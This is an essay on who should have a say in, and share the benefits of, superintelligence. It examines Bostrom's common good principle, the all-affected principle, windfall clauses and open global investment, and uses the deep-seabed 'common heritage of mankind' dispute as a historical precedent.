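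The all-affected principle has a well-known circularity problem. Before a town votes on a new factory, somebody has to decide who counts as affected, but that depends on what the town decides, which depends on who votes. Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) concluded that the vote should go to everyone any possible decision might affect, which in practice means nearly everybody on Earth. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but objects that a principle that includes everybody can't draw the boundaries of a democracy, which was its purpose.

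That objection is serious for a town council but hardly matters for superintelligence, because everyone could die in an extinction and there is no boundary to draw. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* also replies that the principle identifies who has a claim to be included, based on their essential interests in developing and governing their own lives, and was never a blueprint for political organization. A technology that could kill people, or leave them permanently subject to someone else, clearly affects those interests.

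Even if everyone is entitled to a vote, some votes might count for more than others. Angell and Huseby discuss two weighting rules in *The All Affected Principle*. One weights each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. The other, from Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone the same total voting power to distribute among decisions as they like. The two rules lead to similar results for superintelligence because everyone could lose their life. Investors could also lose a fortune, but that adds little to the loss of their lives.

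Cosmic abundance makes the common good principle harder to apply. If vast numbers of future digital people count as affected, whoever claimed to speak for them could overrule everyone alive. The problem also arises on Earth, because future generations have interests too, but living people are a larger share of those affected there.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that a developer needs a political justification for the values it gives an AI, because nobody knows for certain which values are correct. The developer could get that justification by giving everyone affected a say in the AI's values. If people knew for certain which values were correct, the developer could justify its choice by pointing to them, without needing anyone's permission.

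Bostrom also worries about moral ignorance, but he considers a different remedy, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's. Bostrom suggests that a Taliban member and a Swedish humanist might both agree to this, since each expects better-informed people to come around to their own view. He says in endnote 47 that the common good principle is consistent with the proposal.

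Yudkowsky's proposal would spread influence over the future very widely without asking anyone. The AI would estimate what people would want under ideal conditions, and the programmers would decide whose wishes to include and how to extrapolate them. Someone who thought the estimate was wrong could not appeal, unless the AI concluded that people wanted a democratic government and set one up. Bostrom mentions that possibility, but people would then have votes only because the AI had concluded that they wanted democracy.

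### The generous dictator

Suppose a dictator with a superintelligence pays every person on Earth $40,000 a year and consults no one. A much less successful project pays everyone $100 a year, but it is run by an elected board that explains its decisions and must resign if voters reject it. The dictator satisfies the benefit part of the common good principle far better. The other part requires "widely shared ethical ideals", but a dictator could respect those too and still refuse to hold an election.

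*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) sets out several theories of legitimacy that are relevant to such a ruler. John Rawls holds that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. The dictator fails both tests, no matter how large the payments are.

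Joseph Raz's theory is more favorable. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A kind and extremely intelligent ruler might pass this test on drug safety or traffic. But Raz makes an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, and the future of humanity is a plausible example.

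Plenty of people would still choose the $40,000. Someone who can't afford insulin has good reason to care more about income than about a vote. But the income lasts only as long as the dictator is willing and able to provide it. If there is a 5% chance each year that the dictator loses interest or a meaner successor takes over, the payments will last twenty years on average. Anyone who hopes to live for the 1,400 years that Bostrom imagines in his paper on timing would spend almost all of them without the money. A vote is therefore worth having partly because it protects the payments, whether they are $100 or $40,000.

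A ruler can also sincerely promise to benefit people who never accepted its rule. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave Britain, France and several other countries control over former German and Ottoman territories. Its Covenant called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilisation", but the inhabitants couldn't dismiss the countries that governed them. The complaint that AI companies talk about benefiting humanity to avoid accountability has the same basis, because benefiting people doesn't replace asking for their consent.

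Companies already exercise a milder form of such power, and it raises problems of legitimacy even without superintelligence. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) observes that private firms set rules about speech and access for huge numbers of people, often outside the institutions whose authority the public recognizes. It adds that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system can't give reasons for them.

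### How eight billion people could have a say

Bostrom points out that broad collaboration doesn't require many researchers, which partly answers the common objection that the whole world can't run a research project. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor a project through the United Nations General Assembly that employs a single scientist (a PhD student, according to an endnote). Conversely, a project with staff from every country could answer to one person.

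The General Assembly would be an odd representative, though. Each state has one vote, so the 97 least populous members form a majority despite having less than 5% of the world's people. Many member governments also didn't win a free election.

People could have a say over superintelligence without controlling technical decisions, though even with perfect representation each person would have only one vote among billions. They could vote on whether and when to build it, which rights it must respect, and who oversees the project. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public help write the principles on which companies train their models, with "AI courts" to show how those principles apply to concrete cases. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues similarly that citizens should deliberate about an AI system's data, its objectives and the remedies for harm it does. Both proposals fit an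 existing country much better than the whole world, because legislatures or public agencies would have to organize the process.

Security is a harder problem. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom asks how a project with staff from nearly 200 countries could keep its research from leaking before anyone had made it safe. He also doubts that an international body could work fast enough to compete, or that those now in power would fund it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might be worth favoring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, if that is needed to prevent a catastrophe that separate countries couldn't prevent together. In that case, safety and legitimacy could conflict directly.

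Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* considers a compromise in which a coalition of countries leads the project. This would be more feasible than a project led by the UN, make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and be less prone to deadlock in the Security Council. It would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. The essay tentatively concludes that some kind of international project is better than the other feasible options.

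Giving people a say over the money is easier than giving them a say over the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues list political legitimacy among the requirements for distributing a windfall, along with effective philanthropy, protection from improper influence and the support of AI laboratories. They recommend public and expert deliberation on the details. But the firm would contract with a "distributor", the organization that receives the money, so the beneficiaries wouldn't be parties to the contract. If the distributor were a trust, the beneficiaries could normally sue trustees who misused the funds. The beneficiaries still wouldn't have any influence over whether the firm built a dangerous system, and the clause would begin to pay out only after that decision.

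The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, emphasizes public consent instead and doesn't mention sharing the proceeds. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Winning public support and satisfying a windfall clause are separate requirements, and a company could do either one without the other.

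Surveys give some idea of what people want. When the institute polled 2,000 American adults around the same time, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns on this subject, and its question was more about safety than consent. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, roughly six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, which could mean something as limited as better privacy settings. The survey that found majority support for public stakes in AI companies was about ownership, but it too covered only the United States. None of these surveys measured how many Americans would give people in other countries, such as Azerbaijan, an equal vote.

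Governments have made little progress on sharing AI's benefits or giving people a say in its development. The White House accord of September 2026 could make AI less dangerous for everybody, but it doesn't give the public a share of the profits or a vote on what companies build.

### What everyone might already own

Bostrom's claim that the potential of superintelligence "belongs" to humanity could mean that humanity owns the raw materials superintelligence would use, which at cosmic scale are the stars. Nobody made the stars, and no one has a better claim to a distant galaxy than anyone else. John Locke thought that people could acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others.

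Abundance makes Locke's condition easier to satisfy. A company that took one galaxy out of four billion would leave plenty for everyone else, so it would owe them little. They would have a strong complaint only if it took everything or stopped them from reaching the rest. On Earth, good land and minerals are scarce, so taking some leaves less for other people. Common ownership of natural resources is therefore a stronger argument for sharing when resources are limited. But it then covers a smaller part of the gains, because most of an AI company's profits don't come from land or minerals.

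Common ownership can work at this scale. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000 each, from a fund built on oil revenue. Alaskans can vote for the legislators who set the amount.

A common-ownership claim based on inherited knowledge would cover more of the gains from AI than one based on resources in space. Companies train AI on text that billions of people wrote, using mathematics and science that earlier generations discovered, often with public money. None of this knowledge came from space, so the claim doesn't depend on cosmic abundance. It is hard to say how much of the profit comes from this inheritance, because it and the developer's work may both be indispensable, in which case all of the profit could be credited to either one.

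One way to divide a joint product is the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined. If the inheritance is useless without a developer and a developer can do nothing without the inheritance, each gets half. If any one of n developers could have done the job equally well, the part due to the inheritance is

n / (n + 1).

With three equally capable laboratories, it would be three quarters. The closer the race, the less the winner can claim that superintelligence exists because of its own contribution. The formula doesn't include the size of the prize, so the result is the same at every scale.

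This calculation assumes that people have a right to be paid for knowledge they left for anyone to use, which a critic would deny. Nobody pays royalties to the heirs of Pythagoras, for example. Most of the people who built the inheritance are dead, and people alive today didn't create what the dead left behind. A writer has a better claim if a company used their copyrighted book without permission, but that claim belongs to the writer, not to humanity.

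The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the opposing view, that developers may keep what they earn. He imagined a medical researcher who makes a new cure from materials anybody can buy. If the researcher refuses to share it, other people are no worse off than if the cure had never existed, and they can still look for one of their own. Many AI developers could describe themselves this way. Their investors also took large financial risks, and might not have if they had expected to hand over the proceeds.

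Nozick didn't think someone could take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they liked, because that would leave others worse off. A winner that used superintelligence to stop everyone else from building their own would be much more like the water hole's owner than the researcher. But a company that earned a great deal in an open market, left its rivals alone and endangered nobody could reasonably invoke Nozick against an equal split.

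Bostrom writes in an endnote that an ethical project could reward those who helped it succeed, but with at most a modest portion of the benefits. He compares giving them more to a charity spending 90% of its income on performance bonuses for fundraisers. The comparison works only if the project already holds the gains on everyone's behalf, as a charity holds its donations, and Nozick and Bostrom disagree about whether it does.

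### Votes for shareholders

By 2025 Bostrom was considering a proposal that relies on private property. Under open global investment, companies would develop AGI within a framework of government rules and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Shareholders would get profits and votes. In the republished version of the proposal, Bostrom describes the model as "basically the status quo", or more precisely as something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He says he isn't putting it forward with great conviction.

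Bostrom defends global share ownership mostly by comparing it with the alternatives. If the United States nationalized AGI, 95.8% of the world's people would have no ownership or influence, and Americans might not have much either. Harry Truman, for example, didn't learn of the Manhattan Project until he became president. Bostrom also calculates Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American national project would score about 0.96, even if every citizen had an equal stake, while global share ownership would score perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

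By this measure, open investment is slightly less unequal, but both figures are extremely high on a scale where equal stakes for everyone would score 0. The coefficient also doesn't show how little the change would help the poorest, who have almost no say in either case. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but says that governments, charities or religious organizations could buy shares for them.

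The companies could also separate profits from votes. In Bostrom's illustration, a share carries 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would control 91% of the votes. A UN fund that owned 5% of the company in ordinary shares would receive 5% of the dividends but cast less than half a percent of the votes. Bostrom says that both profits and votes should ideally be widely distributed, but his model doesn't guarantee it.

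This isn't what the all-affected principle requires, since extinction would affect people equally whether or not they owned stock. The Intelsat consortium, which built a global satellite network, is closer to a compromise. Its members mostly voted in proportion to their investment and use of the system, but in one of its two governing bodies each country had one vote.

In the paper, Bostrom presents cosmic abundance as a reason why open investment might be unnecessary. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everybody alive could have about ten solar systems without buying shares. Bostrom doubts that such abundance will arrive, and adds that visible shares would reassure rivals more than a distant promise and that some people will want to take part in governing the company. Neither of these two reasons for sharing ownership requires cosmic abundance,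 and the second would still apply if everyone were sure of their ten solar systems.

### The common heritage of mankind

The deep seabed shows what can happen to an early promise that something belongs to everyone. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese cover large areas of the Pacific floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that no country should be able to claim them. He predicted that an international agency could soon earn several billion dollars a year from the seabed, mainly for poor countries. That would have been far less than 1% of world output.

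In 1970 the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind". The vote was 108 to 0, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favor. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the declaration into law in 1982. Article 137 vests all rights to the seabed's minerals in mankind as a whole, and Article 140 requires equitable sharing of the financial benefits. The convention also created the International Seabed Authority, which has an assembly where every member state has one vote. The convention therefore promised people both a share of the benefits and a say, at least through their governments.

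The United States refused to sign. Its companies were among the leaders in seabed mining, and one international consortium had already raised hundreds of tons of nodules in a 1978 trial. President Reagan objected to several of the mining rules, including one that could force companies to sell their technology to the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. Other industrial countries had similar complaints. In 1994, just before the convention took effect, governments adopted an agreement that replaced the terms they disliked most:

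| | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Miners could have to sell it to the Enterprise on commercial terms | No such duty |
| Payment on output | 5% of the metals' value for ten years, then 12%, or a smaller charge plus part of the profits | No fixed rate; payments should be similar to those for mining on land |
| Production | Limits tied to demand for nickel | No such limits |
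| The Enterprise | Member states had to help fund its first mine | Must start with joint ventures; states need not fund a mine |
| Seat on the governing council | One for the largest consumer of the minerals | One for the largest economy in 1994, the United States, if it joins |

The revised package kept the words "common heritage" but dropped much of what would have made them expensive for the frontrunners. President Clinton sent the package to the Senate, which has never approved it.

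In the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the US Congress noted that the country had voted for the common heritage principle, but said it had done so expecting a later treaty to define the principle. Congress also included something like a small windfall clause, a tax amounting to 0.75% of the metals' market value, to fund any sharing that a future treaty might require. The tax expired in 1990, before commercial mining began. A firm that promised to share AI profits for ten years could likewise keep its promise without sharing anything, if the profits came later.

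In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up licenses and permits under the 1980 Act, including those for international waters. The order also asked officials to study the feasibility of an international mechanism for sharing the benefits, though the United States would now decide the terms of any sharing.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary within days. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), its exploration application was the first the government had certified under the Act since Trump took office. The center, a campaign group, sued in September 2026 because officials hadn't released the relevant documents for public review. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit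 Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December. Another applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced on December 4 that the same agency had found its exploration application fully compliant. The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* compares the total area claimed under American law with the area the Authority has licensed.

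The Authority still has no rules for commercial mining, and after more than half a century nobody has received a dividend from the common heritage. The Authority's council delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, but more than 40 governments want a moratorium, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports. In *The seabed is not a no-man’s land*, Petrovich (2026) accuses the United States of trying to appropriate what belongs to all humanity.

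### What the seabed suggests about early norms

The deep-seabed negotiations followed the path that Bostrom recommends for the common good principle, from a vague moral commitment to a treaty with specific requirements. The frontrunner accepted the commitment but rejected the treaty. Bostrom hopes that parties will agree early because none of them knows who will win, but by the time governments were negotiating over seabed mining, they had a good idea of whose companies could do it, as they already do with AI.

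Governments fought over these terms for decades even though the money was modest. If a mine sold $1 billion of metal a year, the 12% charge in the original convention would have raised $120 million, or about 1.4 cents for each person alive today. Evidently, common ownership attracted support, and the frontrunner rejected it, without a vast prize at stake. American officials also objected to how the Authority would make decisions, so generous payments alone might not have persuaded them to join.

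It's harder to tell how much the norm achieved. Nobody mined the seabed commercially for decades, but low metal prices and technical problems could explain that on their own. Still, most countries have accepted the convention, and contractors have applied to the Authority for permission instead of taking the nodules without it. The norm seems to have restrained those who joined more than the state that had most to gain from staying out.

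Duties to avoid harm may also outlast duties to share. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that the convention's rules on preventing pollution and assessing environmental damage are separable from its bargain over who gets the minerals. He thinks the main ones bind the United States as customary law, which applies even to countries that haven't signed a treaty. Sediment clouds from a mine spread beyond its licensed area. If he is right, a frontrunner could refuse to share its gains from AI and still have safety obligations, though courts may not accept his argument.

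Seabed minerals differ from superintelligence in ways that affect both the common ownership and legitimacy arguments. Nodules would lie on the ocean floor even if no mining company existed, so a miner can't claim to have created them. An AI developer has a better claim to its product, though not to the stars it might later reach. But superintelligence, unlike a mine, could give its owner power over every government or kill everyone, so the case for giving the whole world a say is much stronger.

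The world also lost little while diplomats spent nine years negotiating the convention and another twelve bringing it into force. AI companies could build several generations of models in that time, and a treaty that took as long might take effect only after the race between them was over.

Countries can still put pressure on a seabed miner that ignores the Authority. Wang (2026), in *Combating unregulated mining*, notes that treaties can't bind states that haven't joined, but suggests borrowing methods from the fight against illegal fishing. Governments could close their ports to the ships involved and restrict the sale of what they bring back. These methods work because a mining company needs ports and customers. An AI company needs chips, electricity and customers, so governments could put similar pressure on it until it gained a decisive strategic advantage.
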